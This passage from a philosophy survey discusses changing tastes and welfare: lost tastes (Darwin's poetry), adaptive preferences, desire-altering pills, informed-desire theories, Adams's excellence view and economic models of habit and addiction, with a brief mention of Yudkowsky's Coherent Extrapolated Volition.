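| Marriage | Married person | −2 | 0 |
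| Marriage | Single person | 6 | 8 |

The philosopher and the fiddler each prefer their own life, while the married and single people each prefer the other's. Telling the chooser to follow whichever preferences she will actually have doesn't help, because then Oxford is best only if she goes there, and she is still deciding. Better information may not help either. Some people want to be married only if they will still want it once they are, but someone who thinks marriage is sacred wants to be married even if they will later stop caring about it, so learning that they will stop won't change their mind.

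Bykvist proposes comparing only the figures in the "own life" column, so that each possible self's attitude counts only towards the value of the life that self leads. The fiddler favours his life to degree 8 and the philosopher is indifferent to hers, so fiddling is better. Staying single is better than marrying, by 6 to −2, even though the single person will always wish they had married. Bykvist argues that any harm this regret does to the single life is already counted in the 6, which measures the person's attitude to the whole life, including the regret.

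Accepting this proposal means giving up a principle that seems almost undeniable: if a person would prefer life A to life B whichever of them they led, then A is better for them. Suppose that if someone led A, they would be indifferent to A (0) and dislike B (−2), and if they led B, they would like B (6) and like A even more (8). They would prefer A either way. But Bykvist concludes that B is better for them, because they would like B while living it and be indifferent to A while living it.

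He also shows that the principle can rank lives in a circle. Suppose a person leading A would rank C first, then A, then B. If they led B, they would rank A first, then B, then C, and if they led C, they would rank B first, then C, then A. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and both selves concerned agree each time, although each self's ranking is consistent. This seems a good reason to distrust the principle, at least when the lives change the person who leads them.

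The proposal also requires us to compare the strength of attitudes held by selves who will never both exist. Bykvist replies that we compare feelings across people all the time, as when we say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. That is a fair answer when one self loves her life and the other hates it, but it is less clear what would make it true that one self favours her life to degree 8 and the other to degree 7.

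A detail of the marriage example is a bigger problem for the argument from lost tastes than the problem of measurement. The person who marries dislikes being married because they have adopted perfectionist ideas about what a marriage should be. Exacting standards therefore count against the life in which a person acquires them. A musician whose ear improves until most performances disappoint her may favour her life less than she would have with an untrained ear. Losing a taste can also raise how much a person favours their life. If the forgetful Darwin favours his life at 8, and a Darwin who had kept up his Milton would have favoured his at 7, the comparison ranks the forgetful life higher.

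Bykvist later applied the same rule to periods within a single life, and Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, objects that it leaves out attitudes that matter. Her example is based on Nagel's. In youth a woman rates her adventurous early years at 10 and her quiet old age at −5. In old age she rates the early years at −3 and the quiet ones at 7. Bykvist's rule counts only her attitude to each period during that period, so it compares 10 with 7. Moreno distinguishes how well off the woman is during a period from how good that period is for her. She thinks the first depends on everything the woman cares about at the time, including, in youth, the old age she dreads. Adding the ratings she gives at each age yields 5 for youth and 4 for old age. The second depends on what she thinks of the period at every age, and adding the ratings each period receives yields 7 for youth and 2 for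 old age.

Moreno suspects that we find Bykvist's rule natural because so many of our attitudes to other times are hypothetical. Someone who loves grapes but knows they will stop liking them wants some now and does not care whether they get any at eighty. But if the young Darwin had dreaded an old age without poetry, his desire to avoid it would have been an actual one, and Moreno sees no good reason to ignore it just because its fulfilment depended on what happened forty years later.

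### Sour grapes and small mercies

The debate about adaptive preferences, unlike the discussion so far, depends on why a person's desires change. An adaptive preference is one that a person forms by adjusting to what is available. The standard example is the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), contrasted this process, which happens without the person's awareness, with a deliberate effort to want what one can have. He also suggested that adaptation, unlike learning, reverses when the person's circumstances change back. Someone who moves from the country to a city and comes to prefer it may have learned what cities offer, or may only have adjusted. If they move back and promptly prefer the country again, then by this test they had only adjusted.

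Elster's test does not distinguish lost tastes from learning, because either change can last when the old option is available. If someone put the grapes within the fox's reach, he would presumably want them and enjoy them, since his palate has not changed. Darwin had Shakespeare within reach, tried him again and felt sick. His preference did not reverse, so by Elster's test the change looks like learning, but it may have been damage to his capacity for enjoyment.

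Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum were concerned with people who adjust their desires to severe deprivation. In *On Ethics and Economics* (1987), Sen wrote about beggars, landless labourers and dominated housewives who learn to take pleasure in small mercies so that they can go on living. Their deprivation looks small if we measure it by pleasure or fulfilled desire. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he cited a health survey carried out in Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In the survey, 48.5 per cent of widowers said that they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of widows. Widows were among the most deprived people in rural Bengal, so it is hard to believe that they were so much healthier. Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water. Because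 they had known no other way to live, they seem to have felt no anger about their situation until a government programme encouraged them to question it.

Philosophers disagree about whether adaptive preferences are faulty and, if so, whether the fault lies in how they formed or in what they are preferences for. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* argues that the fault is in the person's reasoning. On this account, some people who adapt change the meaning of the reasons that support their new preference. The fox in the fable, for example, may still call bad grapes sour but have changed what he counts as sour.

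A preference cannot be condemned merely because it arose from limited options, since people sensibly adjust to their limits all the time. Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, gives the example of a teenager who longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice. Parents who interest her in painting or sport do her a favour, even though her new preference will be adaptive. Bruckner, in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, argues that many preferences philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. He separates good ones from bad ones by asking whether the person would endorse the preference on reflection. This test might well rule out the fox's preference, if he would be embarrassed to learn how he came by his opinion of the grapes, but it would not rule out the forgetful Darwin's preference for novels, since he could reflect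 on it at length and find nothing wrong with it. Dale Dorsey goes further in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017), arguing that adaptation as such is never the problem, so if an adaptive preference is defective, it must be for some other reason.

Nussbaum judges such preferences partly by their objects. She lists capabilities, including bodily health, that she thinks every person should have, and she distrusts a preference that leads someone to settle for less. In *The Minority Body* (2016), Elizabeth Barnes shows how this approach can go wrong. Many disabled people say that their disability is not a misfortune, and other people often put this down to adaptation. Barnes points out that this explanation presupposes that disability is bad, which is what these disabled people deny. Someone could use the same explanation to discount the testimony of any minority who are content with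 a trait that the majority would hate to have. Mill ran into the same difficulty with the dissenters, since in both cases the critic rejects people's testimony because of what they conclude.

In *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully* (2016), Rosa Terlazzo tries to avoid passing judgement on what people want by looking at the options they had when they came to want it. On her account, a woman's preference for a life at home can be fully her own if she had decent alternatives. If she had none, we can condemn her circumstances without condemning domestic life.

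Whether a preference is evidence of what is good for someone depends heavily on how it formed. If the fox would have called the grapes sour whether or not they were sweet, his opinion is no evidence about the grapes. Likewise, a widow's report of good health is no evidence if she would have given it however ill she was. We can apply this test without first deciding whether the object of the preference is good or bad. In Barnes's dispute, the test also rightly puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to discount disabled people's testimony. They have to show empirically that disabled people would report contentment however their lives were going.

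The origin of a preference seems to matter much less for the constitutive claim. If getting what she wants is what makes a woman's life go well, it is hard to see why it should count for less because she had no alternative. A desire theorist can still say that the women in Andhra Pradesh were badly off, since people who have come to accept hunger usually still want to avoid feeling weak and to keep their children from falling ill. If someone had lost even those desires, though, the theorist would have to say that her hunger did her no harm.

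### Changing the person to fit the world

Real deprivation probably never makes people adjust so completely, but philosophers have imagined drugs and machines that would. Zinke quotes Parfit's example of a drug that makes a person wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, which they always have because their supply will last for life. If welfare is the sum of fulfilled desires, the addict's welfare increases every day. Parfit suggested counting only global desires, which concern a person's life as a whole or large parts of it. Most people would prefer not to live as an addict, even with a lifetime supply of the drug.

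*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* adapts a passage in which Richard Arneson described a pill that alters those global desires as well. A man is married to Sam, committed to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. The pill would painlessly remove these desires and leave him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. All of these are easy to come by, so more of his desires would be satisfied over his lifetime. The device in *The Desire Machine* is more thorough. It uses minor neurosurgery to make patients want everything that actually happens, so they lose any motive to act and slide into lethargy. I think most readers would agree that Arneson's pill is the fairer test, because much of the machine's repellence comes from the lethargy, and the man who takes the pill still has things to do.

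People also have desires about their desires. The husband wants to go on loving Sam, and the pill would frustrate that desire. Zinke answers that a careful manipulator would remove the desire to go on loving Sam before changing the love itself. If the husband also had a desire that nobody interfere with that same desire, removing it would frustrate it, but this might be one loss against many gains.

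A desire theorist could instead approve only of changes that make a person's desires more coherent with one another, which would rule out replacing them wholesale. *The Desire Machine* finds this both too strict and too lax. It is too strict because an adult's desires are hardly a coherent extension of the ones he had at five, yet growing up was not a mistake. It is too lax because a person left with no desires at all would be perfectly coherent. Even if the rule worked, it would show only that people should not enter the machine, not that the people inside are badly off.

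*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* defends a "preference-affecting view", on which it is good to satisfy the preferences people have, but there is no value in creating a preference in order to satisfy it. The husband's love of Sam counts against taking the pill, and the pleasure he would take in television does not count in favour of it, because he would want television only if he took the pill. The essay adds that such choices may one day become practical for artificial minds, which would be easier to reprogram than brains.

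Dorsey reaches a similar verdict in *A Theory of Prudence* (2021). His example is Faith, an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take the last of the tests to become one, or she can take a pill that will make her prefer to remain a pilot. Dorsey accepts that she would be equally well off either way, but he thinks prudence favours the tests, because taking the pill cannot create the reason for taking it.

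Heathwood, himself a desire theorist, sees nothing wrong with Faith's pill. He suspects that we are reacting to our dislike of mind-altering drugs, to Faith's many years of wanting to be an astronaut, and to a feeling that astronauts achieve more. To remove these influences, he imagines a man choosing between white and grey paint for his house. The man prefers white now, would come to prefer grey if he thought for longer, and will be happy with either colour for the rest of his life. It would be absurd to tell him that thinking for longer is a mistake.

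Heathwood's most persuasive example is Steven, who has major depression and will spend the rest of his life in Fargo, North Dakota. Either of two drugs would cure him, but one would also make him prefer cold weather and the other warm weather. At present he doesn't care what the weather is like, or even whether he will later live in a climate he likes. He should obviously take the drug that will make him like the cold, although he will have that preference only because he took it.

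Steven's case is a serious problem for the view that creating a satisfied desire is worth nothing. It does not justify Arneson's pill, however, because Steven gives up nothing he is attached to, whereas the husband gives up Sam. One could hold that new satisfactions have some value but do not automatically make up for a destroyed attachment. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* rejects a mixed view of this sort, because a large enough quantity of new satisfactions could still override the wishes of the person being changed. Zinke discusses the rule that we should satisfy people's existing preferences where we can and change them only where we cannot. The rule is sensible, but she doubts that anyone who cares only about total satisfaction can justify it. The obvious justification is respect for people's autonomy, which is a different value.

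These answers also determine what a desire theorist can say about restoring a lost taste. On the preference-affecting view, a treatment that gave the forgetful Darwin back his love of poetry would do him no good in itself, because it would create a desire in order to satisfy it. It would benefit only the real Darwin, who wanted the taste back. On Heathwood's view, the treatment could benefit both men, but a pill that made them like watching paint dry could benefit them just as much, if that liking were as strong and as well satisfied. *The Desire Machine* proposes that a fulfilled desire benefits a person more if its object is more worth wanting, and concedes that this is no longer a purely subjective theory of welfare.

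### Judging a change before and after it

L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that for some of the largest decisions in life, people cannot imagine beforehand which outcome they would like better. Some experiences teach people something they could not have known in advance, such as what durian tastes like. Some also change what a person cares about. Having a first child may do both, and Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021) gives parenthood as an example of a choice that people know is likely to change their values. Paul also imagines an offer to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted say that they love it, would never go back, and cannot explain it to a human. Their enthusiasm is hard to assess because it may only be an effect of becoming a vampire.

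Paul's problem concerns what the chooser can know and Bykvist's concerns what makes one life better than another, but each makes the other worse. Applying Bykvist's rule to a childless person requires knowing how highly they would rate life as a parent if they were one, and if Paul is right, they cannot find this out by imagining it. Paul suggests asking instead whether one wants to discover what the new life is like and who one will become. This seems to give up on evidence too early. A person who cannot imagine the taste of durian can still find out that most people with similar tastes dislike it, which is a good reason to order something else.

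People who have made a change may be sincere and reasonable, though, and still be a poor guide to whether it was worth making. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires* (2009), Elizabeth Harman considers parents deciding whether their deaf baby should have a treatment that would enable him to hear. They might reason that if they decline, they will come to love their son as he is and will be glad they declined. This may well be true, and their gladness may be entirely reasonable, since loving parents do not usually wish their child had turned out very different. But it does not follow that they should decline, because they would be glad out of attachment to the son they have, not because they had discovered that a hearing life would have been worse for him.

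Harman's example assumes that the treatment would make the boy's life better, which Barnes would question. The parents' reasoning is weak even without that assumption, because they would presumably have been just as glad if they had chosen the treatment. If 95 in 100 parents are glad whichever choice they make, knowing that one will be glad favours neither choice. If 95 were glad after one choice and 60 after the other, the difference would be some evidence for the first, though it might still reflect the parents' attachment more than the merit of the choice. The same reasoning is much better when someone uses it to get out of bed for a run, because they do not expect to be equally glad if they stay in bed.

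Terlazzo argues in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (2017) that once an experience has transformed a person, what she now prefers may be better for her than the alternatives, even though her earlier self would have done better to undergo a different transformation. On this view, novels may have been the best reading for Darwin at sixty-seven, even if an hour of poetry a week would have been better for him at thirty-five.

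If people tend to become attached to the lives they have, their regrets may be more informative than their approval, because we would expect them to approve of their present tastes whether they had learned something, lost something or merely changed. Darwin had good reason to be attached to a life in which he had written *On the Origin of Species*, but he still thought he had lost something. Attachment cannot explain his regret, although nostalgia might.

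## Correcting desires with information, and requiring that what is enjoyed be good

The forgetful Darwin does not remember that he once loved poetry, so one might hope to correct his preferences by giving him the information he lacks. A desire theorist who takes this approach counts only idealised preferences, which are what a person would want if their information, experience or reasoning were better in some stated way. A more drastic correction also requires that what a person enjoys be worth enjoying.

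### Brandt's test and Railton's adviser

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive, or arise from, a procedure he named cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly and vividly pictures the relevant facts at suitable moments. Nobody praises or scolds them, so any change comes from the facts alone. Suppose a man has disliked dogs ever since one bit him when he was four. His aversion might fade if he regularly called to mind how few dogs bite, and if it would, it is irrational by Brandt's test. If it would persist however often he did this, it is rational.

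This makes the test bad at detecting lost tastes. The forgetful Darwin could spend a year picturing every fact about Milton's verse and the pleasure it gives other readers, and still not want to open the book, so his indifference would pass the test. Picturing facts vividly can also destroy an enjoyment. Allan Gibbard, in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), imagined someone who would become neurotic about eating in company if he vividly pictured what was going on in everyone's digestive tract. His wish to dine with friends would fail Brandt's test, although it seems sensible.

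Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), appeals instead to the advice a better-informed self would give. He imagines A+, a version of a person A who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and reasons flawlessly about means and ends. Railton asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's place. What A+ wants for himself may not suit A, who may, for example, badly need information that A+ already has. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie does not know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows both, and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

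In Railton's account, the fluids are good for Lonnie because of the facts from which the adviser reasons, not because the adviser wishes him to have them. Those facts include Lonnie's existing tastes and his ability to acquire new ones. So if an hour of poetry a week would revive Darwin's old pleasure in it, his adviser, Darwin-Plus, might well want him to spend the hour. If Darwin had lost the capacity for good, Darwin-Plus would presumably leave him to his novels.

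Railton also explains how real people, who have no such adviser, come to want what is good for them. Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse. Later he happens to buy some 7-Up and recovers, and after several more trips he wants clear drinks whenever he feels this way. Railton admits the process is unreliable, and people often live a normal life without recognising some of their most fundamental interests. For someone who has lost a taste, the process may even lead them away from what is good for them. Giving up poetry does not make the forgetful Darwin ill, so nothing prompts him to go back to it. If he tries *King Lear*, it nauseates him, and he learns to avoid it just as Lonnie learned to avoid milk.

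### Can information restore a capacity?

A person can know all about an enjoyment without being able to have it. *What must be lost* (Bailey, 2023) discusses a remark by the philosopher Alexander Nehamas that he despised trees. Someone who despises trees could study the psychology of awe until he could predict which visitors a grove of giant sequoias would overwhelm. He could even accept that he was missing something and still see nothing awesome in the grove.

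Memory gets closer, but it may not be enough either. As a child Bailey adored Rococo art, but she now loves only symmetry and stark forms. When she looks at Fragonard's *The Swing*, she remembers how strongly such pictures used to affect her but can no longer see what there was to admire. She also cites experiments by the psychologist Linda Levine and her colleagues, who found that the more people's view of an event has changed, the less accurately they recall how they felt about it at the time. Levine attributes this to people filling gaps in their memory with their present opinion. If so, someone who now finds poetry dull may remember enjoying it less than they did.

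The ideal self therefore needs experiences as well as facts. David Sobel gives a principled reason for this in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009). People who want or reject something without knowing what it is like are responding to it as they imagine it. A man who has never tasted pineapple, for example, may have no desire for it and yet love it if he tried it. Sobel is answering David Enoch, who compared desires to a watch. We replace a watch's battery because there is a correct time for it to show. If the watch's reading determined the time, we would have no reason to repair it. Likewise, if desires make things good, there seems to be no reason to improve them. Sobel replies that there is an independent fact to get right, namely what the option would be like to experience, and that this is not a fact about value.

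That seems a good answer for pineapple. It is incomplete for *King Lear*, because Darwin's experience of the play depends on his taste. An accurate forecast is that the play would nauseate him as he is at sixty-seven, but delight him if his taste were restored. The adviser still needs some standard for comparing life with that taste to life without it.

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that Railton never supplies this standard. An adviser with a trained palate wants fine wine for himself but not for his untrained counterpart, who would not enjoy it enough to justify the price. The advice is sensible, but it uses pleasure to settle what is good for the person, which the theory was supposed to explain in terms of desire. Shemmer proposes that the adviser should give only advice that the person, or someone they have reason to trust, could in principle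 see the justification for, and that any other advice is an imposition. But he thinks nobody could verify what the adviser's private experiences felt like, so under this rule the adviser can do little more than point out means to things the person already wants. Shemmer imagines going to a Bond film in the mood for action, finding it a good action film, and having a terrible time. A drama would have been better for him, but the adviser could not have justified recommending one.

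Shemmer concludes that we must give up either the theory or our intuition about the drama. But his rule looks too strict. Sobel remarks that only a "genuinely weird person" would refuse to ask locals which restaurants are good. We often trust other people's reports of private pleasures, especially when their tastes have matched ours before. The forgetful Darwin has less evidence to rely on than most diners, because lovers of poetry no longer share his tastes.

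### One adviser, many lives

An adviser who must have every relevant experience may be impossible. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel called the approach "unworkable". One of his examples is the first kiss. A person could have had any of several first kisses but cannot experience them all, because after one, the rest are no longer first kisses. *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of the debate by the writer Gwern, describes two ways around this. The adviser could live the possible lives in sequence, but memories of earlier lives would affect the later ones. Or the adviser could forget each life before starting the next, which would keep each one fresh but leave separate verdicts that someone still had to combine. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's diagnosis that the limitations these theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

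Even if one mind could hold all the experiences, the order in which it had them might change what it prefers. Researchers who want to know which ice cream a person likes best can vary the order of the flavours and have the person cleanse their palate between them. They cannot do the same with a religious life and a secular one. Railton called it a "big 'if'" whether the order in which beliefs change makes no difference in the end. Ten experiences can come in 3,628,800 orders. If a reader would end up preferring whichever of Byron and Tennyson they read first, two equally informed versions of that reader could give opposite advice.

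Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, doubts that a single personality could appreciate very different lives. Norlin (1995), who reviewed her article, gives the example of choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. To appreciate either life fully, one must already be a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would be so changeable that she would have no personality of her own with which to prefer one. This difficulty is less severe for many lost tastes, since plenty of people enjoy both poetry and novels. But a lover of poetry may find it hard to appreciate the contentment of someone who never thinks about it.

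Rosati also asks why anyone should obey such an adviser. In Norlin's analogy for her point, a woman who hates chocolate need not order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of her wants her to. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, similarly objects that a fully informed counterpart would differ so much from the actual person that it is hard to see why the counterpart's motives should matter, even those he has on that person's behalf.

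Two of Shemmer's cases illustrate the problem of authority. In one, a gay man's informed self has had a relationship with a woman, is now disgusted by homosexuality and wants him to change. In the other, a bigot's informed self has spent two weeks stranded on an island with a gay man, now respects gay people and wants the bigot to give up his prejudice. Most readers will trust the bigot's informed self but not the gay man's. Both informed selves have more experience than the men they advise, so readers must be relying on some view about which change was an improvement.

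Defenders of idealised preferences have answered these objections in several ways. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies to Rosati that a person's ideals are part of what motivates them, so an adviser who starts from those motives already takes account of the kind of person they hope to be. This reply works for the real Darwin, who wished he still loved poetry, but not for the forgetful one. Gwern reports that Anton Tupa thinks an adviser could assess a life from facts about it without living it, though this is hard to believe in the case of the man who despises trees. Gwern also reports that Stephen Campbell settles for comparing lives in pairs and ranking them roughly, as people do with ice cream. A commenter on Gwern's outline suggests that where equally informed advisers disagree, neither life is better, which is reasonable for Byron and Tennyson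 but much less so for the bigot.

Gwern himself replies that the adviser need not be infallible. This works if the adviser's preferences are evidence of what is good for a person. But most of these theories hold that the preferences make something good for the person, which would mean that the adviser cannot be wrong about it.

The simplest reply is to require less information. Norlin suggests defining full information as everything the person is capable of knowing. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* similarly counts the preferences people are able to form from accurate information and careful judgement, and rejects the perfectly informed self as an untenable extreme. This avoids most of the objections from Sobel, Rosati and Loeb, but the weaker requirement no longer helps with lost tastes. If the forgetful Darwin can no longer know what delight in Milton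 is like, the correction leaves out that knowledge, and his preference for novels stays the same.

In "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested a version of this repair in which a very powerful AI would act on what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The AI would act where these extrapolated wishes agree and hold back where they conflict. Yudkowsky anticipated some of the trouble over order, since he wanted the system to be more cautious when a person's extrapolated wishes are hard to predict, which he called spread. He also wanted it to measure distance, or how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. A wish to have his love of poetry back would be easy to explain to the real Darwin but hard to explain to the forgetful one, so a system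 that acted only on wishes at a short distance would tend to leave unnoticed losses alone.

### Paul the artist and Paul the banker

Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, finds a problem that would remain even if everyone's preferences were fully informed. People care about which preferences they have, as did the husband who wanted to go on loving Sam. Voorhoeve argues that a preference theory should therefore measure welfare by what he calls extended preferences, which are a person's rankings of combinations of circumstances and tastes.

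His example is Paul, a struggling artist who could become a successful banker with a banker's tastes and no appreciation of art. Paul scores each combination of career and tastes from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. As an artist, he gives his present life 0.8. This means he would be indifferent between keeping it and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of the best outcome, success as an artist, and a 20 per cent chance of the worst, struggling as an artist with a banker's tastes. He gives the banker's life 0.3, but would give it 1 if he became the banker.

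Bykvist scores each life by the tastes Paul has while living it. Becoming a banker then raises Paul's welfare from 0.8 to 1, and his present wish to remain a lover of art gets no weight. The rise is also weaker evidence of a gain than it seems, because Paul's tastes in each life set the top and bottom of that life's scale. If we use his present tastes throughout, the same change lowers his welfare from 0.8 to 0.3, but we judge the banker by values he no longer holds.

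Averaging the two scales over time raises the same problem as the Venice fund. Voorhoeve points out that if Paul has had an artist's tastes for thirty years and a banker's for ten, evening classes in art appreciation could count as good for him, although he now sees no value in them. Someone worried about lost tastes might welcome this result, but the reason for it is bad, because averaging would also support classes in something worthless if Paul had been enthusiastic about it for thirty years.

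Voorhoeve suggests measuring welfare instead by a list of goods that people with different values can all recognise. His list includes health, leisure, wealth, time with family and friends and the development of one's capacities. It also includes whatever generally enables people to keep or develop the tastes they want to have.

### Enjoying the excellent

Voorhoeve offers his list as a public standard for people who disagree about the good. Objective accounts go further and list what is in fact good for people, typically knowledge, friendship, achievement and the appreciation of beauty. Some philosophers, following Aristotle, derive the list from human nature. Others defend each item by comparing lives that have it with lives that lack it. On either approach, a simple list may still imply that reading Shakespeare was good for Darwin even when it nauseated him.

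Robert Adams avoids this result in *Finite and Infinite Goods* (1999). He holds that a person's welfare consists mainly in enjoying what is excellent. Enjoying something worthless contributes little, and so does something excellent that the person does not enjoy. The made-up figures below illustrate the view by multiplying enjoyment by excellence, though Adams gives no such formula.

| Evening | Excellence | Enjoyment | Benefit |
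|---|---|---|---|
| Young Darwin reads Milton | 9 | 8 | 72 |
| Old Darwin reads a novel | 5 | 8 | 40 |
| Old Darwin reads *King Lear* | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Old Darwin, taste restored, reads *King Lear* | 9 | 8 | 72 |

The old man enjoys his novel as much as the young man enjoyed Milton, and he has no unsatisfied desire. He is still worse off, because what he can enjoy is less excellent. Sending him *King Lear* would not help, and he would lose a pleasant evening with a novel. The play would be good for him only if his capacity to enjoy it were restored. A pill that made him love watching paint dry would be a poor substitute for the treatment that restored his love of poetry, because if watching paint dry has an excellence of 1, even an enjoyment of 8 yields a benefit of only 8.

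Adams's view also defines each reading of a change in taste. Someone has learned if they come to enjoy excellent things they used to fail to appreciate, and has suffered a loss if they stop being able to enjoy something excellent. If they exchange one thing for another about as good, their taste has merely changed. Neither hedonism nor desire theory can make these distinctions, since they measure only how much a person enjoys or gets what they want. But applying the definitions requires knowing how excellent the things are.

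### How anyone knows what is excellent

Adams, a theist, thinks that things are excellent insofar as they resemble God. One can accept his view of welfare without accepting this, but it shows that he does not define excellence by anyone's taste. Yet people usually discover that a poem is good by enjoying it or by listening to others who do, so in practice the theory seems to depend on the tastes it was meant to correct. Adams treats our present judgements as a starting point that we should always be ready to revise. People proceed this way in most subjects, but the evidence there does not disappear when the observer's tastes change, as the enjoyment of a poem can.

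The reasoning is not completely circular. Lost capacities weaken only the evidence from indifference, so a theorist can give more weight to people who enjoy a thing than to people who are bored by it. But to discount people who greatly enjoy rubbish, the theorist has to point to features that explain why a work is worth enjoying, and others have to be able to check them. The theory also allows that a whole society could lose its taste for poetry and be worse off, with nobody in a position to notice. Defenders of objective accounts should probably accept this, since the argument from lost tastes already implies that it can happen to one person.

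Railton thinks it better to say that a philistine's pleasures lack aesthetic value than to say that they could never be part of anyone's good. Some people may by nature need unappetising things to flourish, and he does not want to rule this out by wishful thinking. His point seems right about people who never had the capacity for anything else, but it has less force against the claim that Darwin, who lost that capacity, would be better off regaining it.

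The opposite complaint is that objective accounts make a person's good too alien to them. Internalism is roughly the view that a thing can benefit someone in itself only if they are capable of caring about it. Sarch (2010) argues that none of Rosati's five arguments for this view succeeds. Adams has little need for this defense, because on his view nothing benefits Darwin until he enjoys it. An internalist could still object to calling the forgetful Darwin worse off for lacking a life he cannot care about. But if practice would bring the taste back, he is in an obvious sense still capable of caring about that life.

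### The risk of paternalism

If other people can know better than Darwin what is good for him, they may feel entitled to arrange his life. Critics raise this objection most often against objective accounts, but they also accuse informed-preference theories of permitting unjustified paternalism. The accusation has some merit, because an official who claims to know what someone would want if better informed is no easier to argue with than one who claims to know what is excellent.

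A theory of welfare does not by itself give anyone permission to interfere. One can think that Darwin would be better off with his taste restored and still think that nobody has the right to restore it against his will. Adams's requirement of enjoyment adds some protection, since making people sit through plays they hate does them no good, but it does not protect them from someone who sets out to change what they enjoy. A reformer who accepted Adams's theory and had a low opinion of novels could justify a good deal of conditioning, and if it worked, the people conditioned would be grateful afterwards.

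People can shape one another's tastes without wronging them. In *Preference-Formation and Personal Good* (2006), Rosati describes good parents as shaping their children's preferences to raise happy, autonomous people. Adults have a much stronger claim to be left alone, and they usually have better evidence about their own good than outsiders do. Railton expects that, other things being equal, people will judge their own interests better than third parties do. Other things are not equal when a person has not noticed a loss, but an outsider who thinks he has found such a case may simply have found someone with different tastes.

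Voorhoeve tries to limit the danger by keeping his list neutral between different views of the good life. This makes the list too broad to identify most losses. It includes developing one's capacities, but gives no basis for ranking poetry above gardening. It does support keeping options open, since it includes the conditions in which people can maintain or develop the tastes they want. The librarian who stocks Darwin's shelves could keep his options open without deciding whether Milton is better than a novel. She could put one volume of verse in with the novels every month, tell Darwin why it is there, and let him send it back unread.

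## Economic models in which past consumption changes taste

Whether a volume of poetry in the monthly parcel would benefit Darwin depends partly on how reading it would affect his taste. Since at least the 1970s, economists have built models in which past consumption affects what a person enjoys now.

### Practice as investment

Alfred Marshall, the Victorian economist, remarked that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, accept the observation but deny that the man's taste changes. In their model, people do not get satisfaction directly from concerts. They use their time and skill to produce something called music appreciation, and that is what they enjoy:

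U = U(M, Z), where M = M(t, S)

U is the person's utility, M is the amount of music appreciation, and Z is everything else they enjoy. The time they spend on music is t, and S is their "consumption capital", the training and experience that make an hour of listening more rewarding. S depends on their education and how much music they have appreciated in the past. The function U never changes. As S grows, each unit of appreciation takes less time to produce, so the experienced listener consumes more of it for the same reason people buy more of a good when its price falls.

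An hour of listening therefore gives enjoyment and also builds skill. The added skill is worth less as people age, because they have fewer years left to use it, and a large stock of skill takes more effort to maintain. Stigler and Becker conclude that the stock may decline in old age. Darwin, however, seems to have lost his taste for poetry well before then.

Some evidence suggests that exposure builds taste. CultureCase (2025) summarises research by Loretta Ho, Blair Wheaton and Shyon Baumann, who found that exposure to music at any time of life makes a taste for classical music and opera more likely, and that longer exposure has a larger effect. This fits the model, but people who keep up music lessons for years may have liked music in the first place.

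Stigler and Becker admit that nobody can prove directly that tastes are stable, and they defend the assumption as useful. It makes a large difference to conclusions about welfare, though it may look like mere relabelling. If Darwin's taste changed, an economist has two rankings of poetry and novels and no obvious way to choose between them. If his taste stayed the same while his skill declined, he now gets less of something he has always valued, so the change is a loss. His behaviour fits both descriptions, but assuming a single fixed utility function rules out a change of taste before anyone has looked at the evidence.

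### When use dulls the pleasure

Stigler and Becker also considered harmful goods such as heroin, where each dose makes later euphoria harder to produce. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, covered both kinds of good with one utility function:

u[y(t), c(t), S(t)]

Here u is the person's utility at time t, c is how much they consume of the habit-forming good, and y is how much they consume of everything else. S is now the stock of past consumption of c. It changes at the rate c − δS, where δ is the speed at which the effects of past consumption wear off. (The full model has a further term for money spent on changing the stock.) A person with T years to live chooses the affordable plan that maximises

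∫₀ᵀ e^(−σt) u[y(t), c(t), S(t)] dt

where σ measures how heavily they discount the future. A larger stock raises utility if the good is beneficial and lowers it if the good is harmful. Either kind of good can be addictive, which in this model means that consuming more today leads the person to consume more later. For that to happen, a larger stock must increase what they gain from another unit.

A harmful addiction therefore has a stronger pull as it becomes less pleasant. The invented figures below show how this is possible.

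| Past use | Enjoyment this year without the drug | Enjoyment this year with it | Gain from using |
|---|---|---|---|
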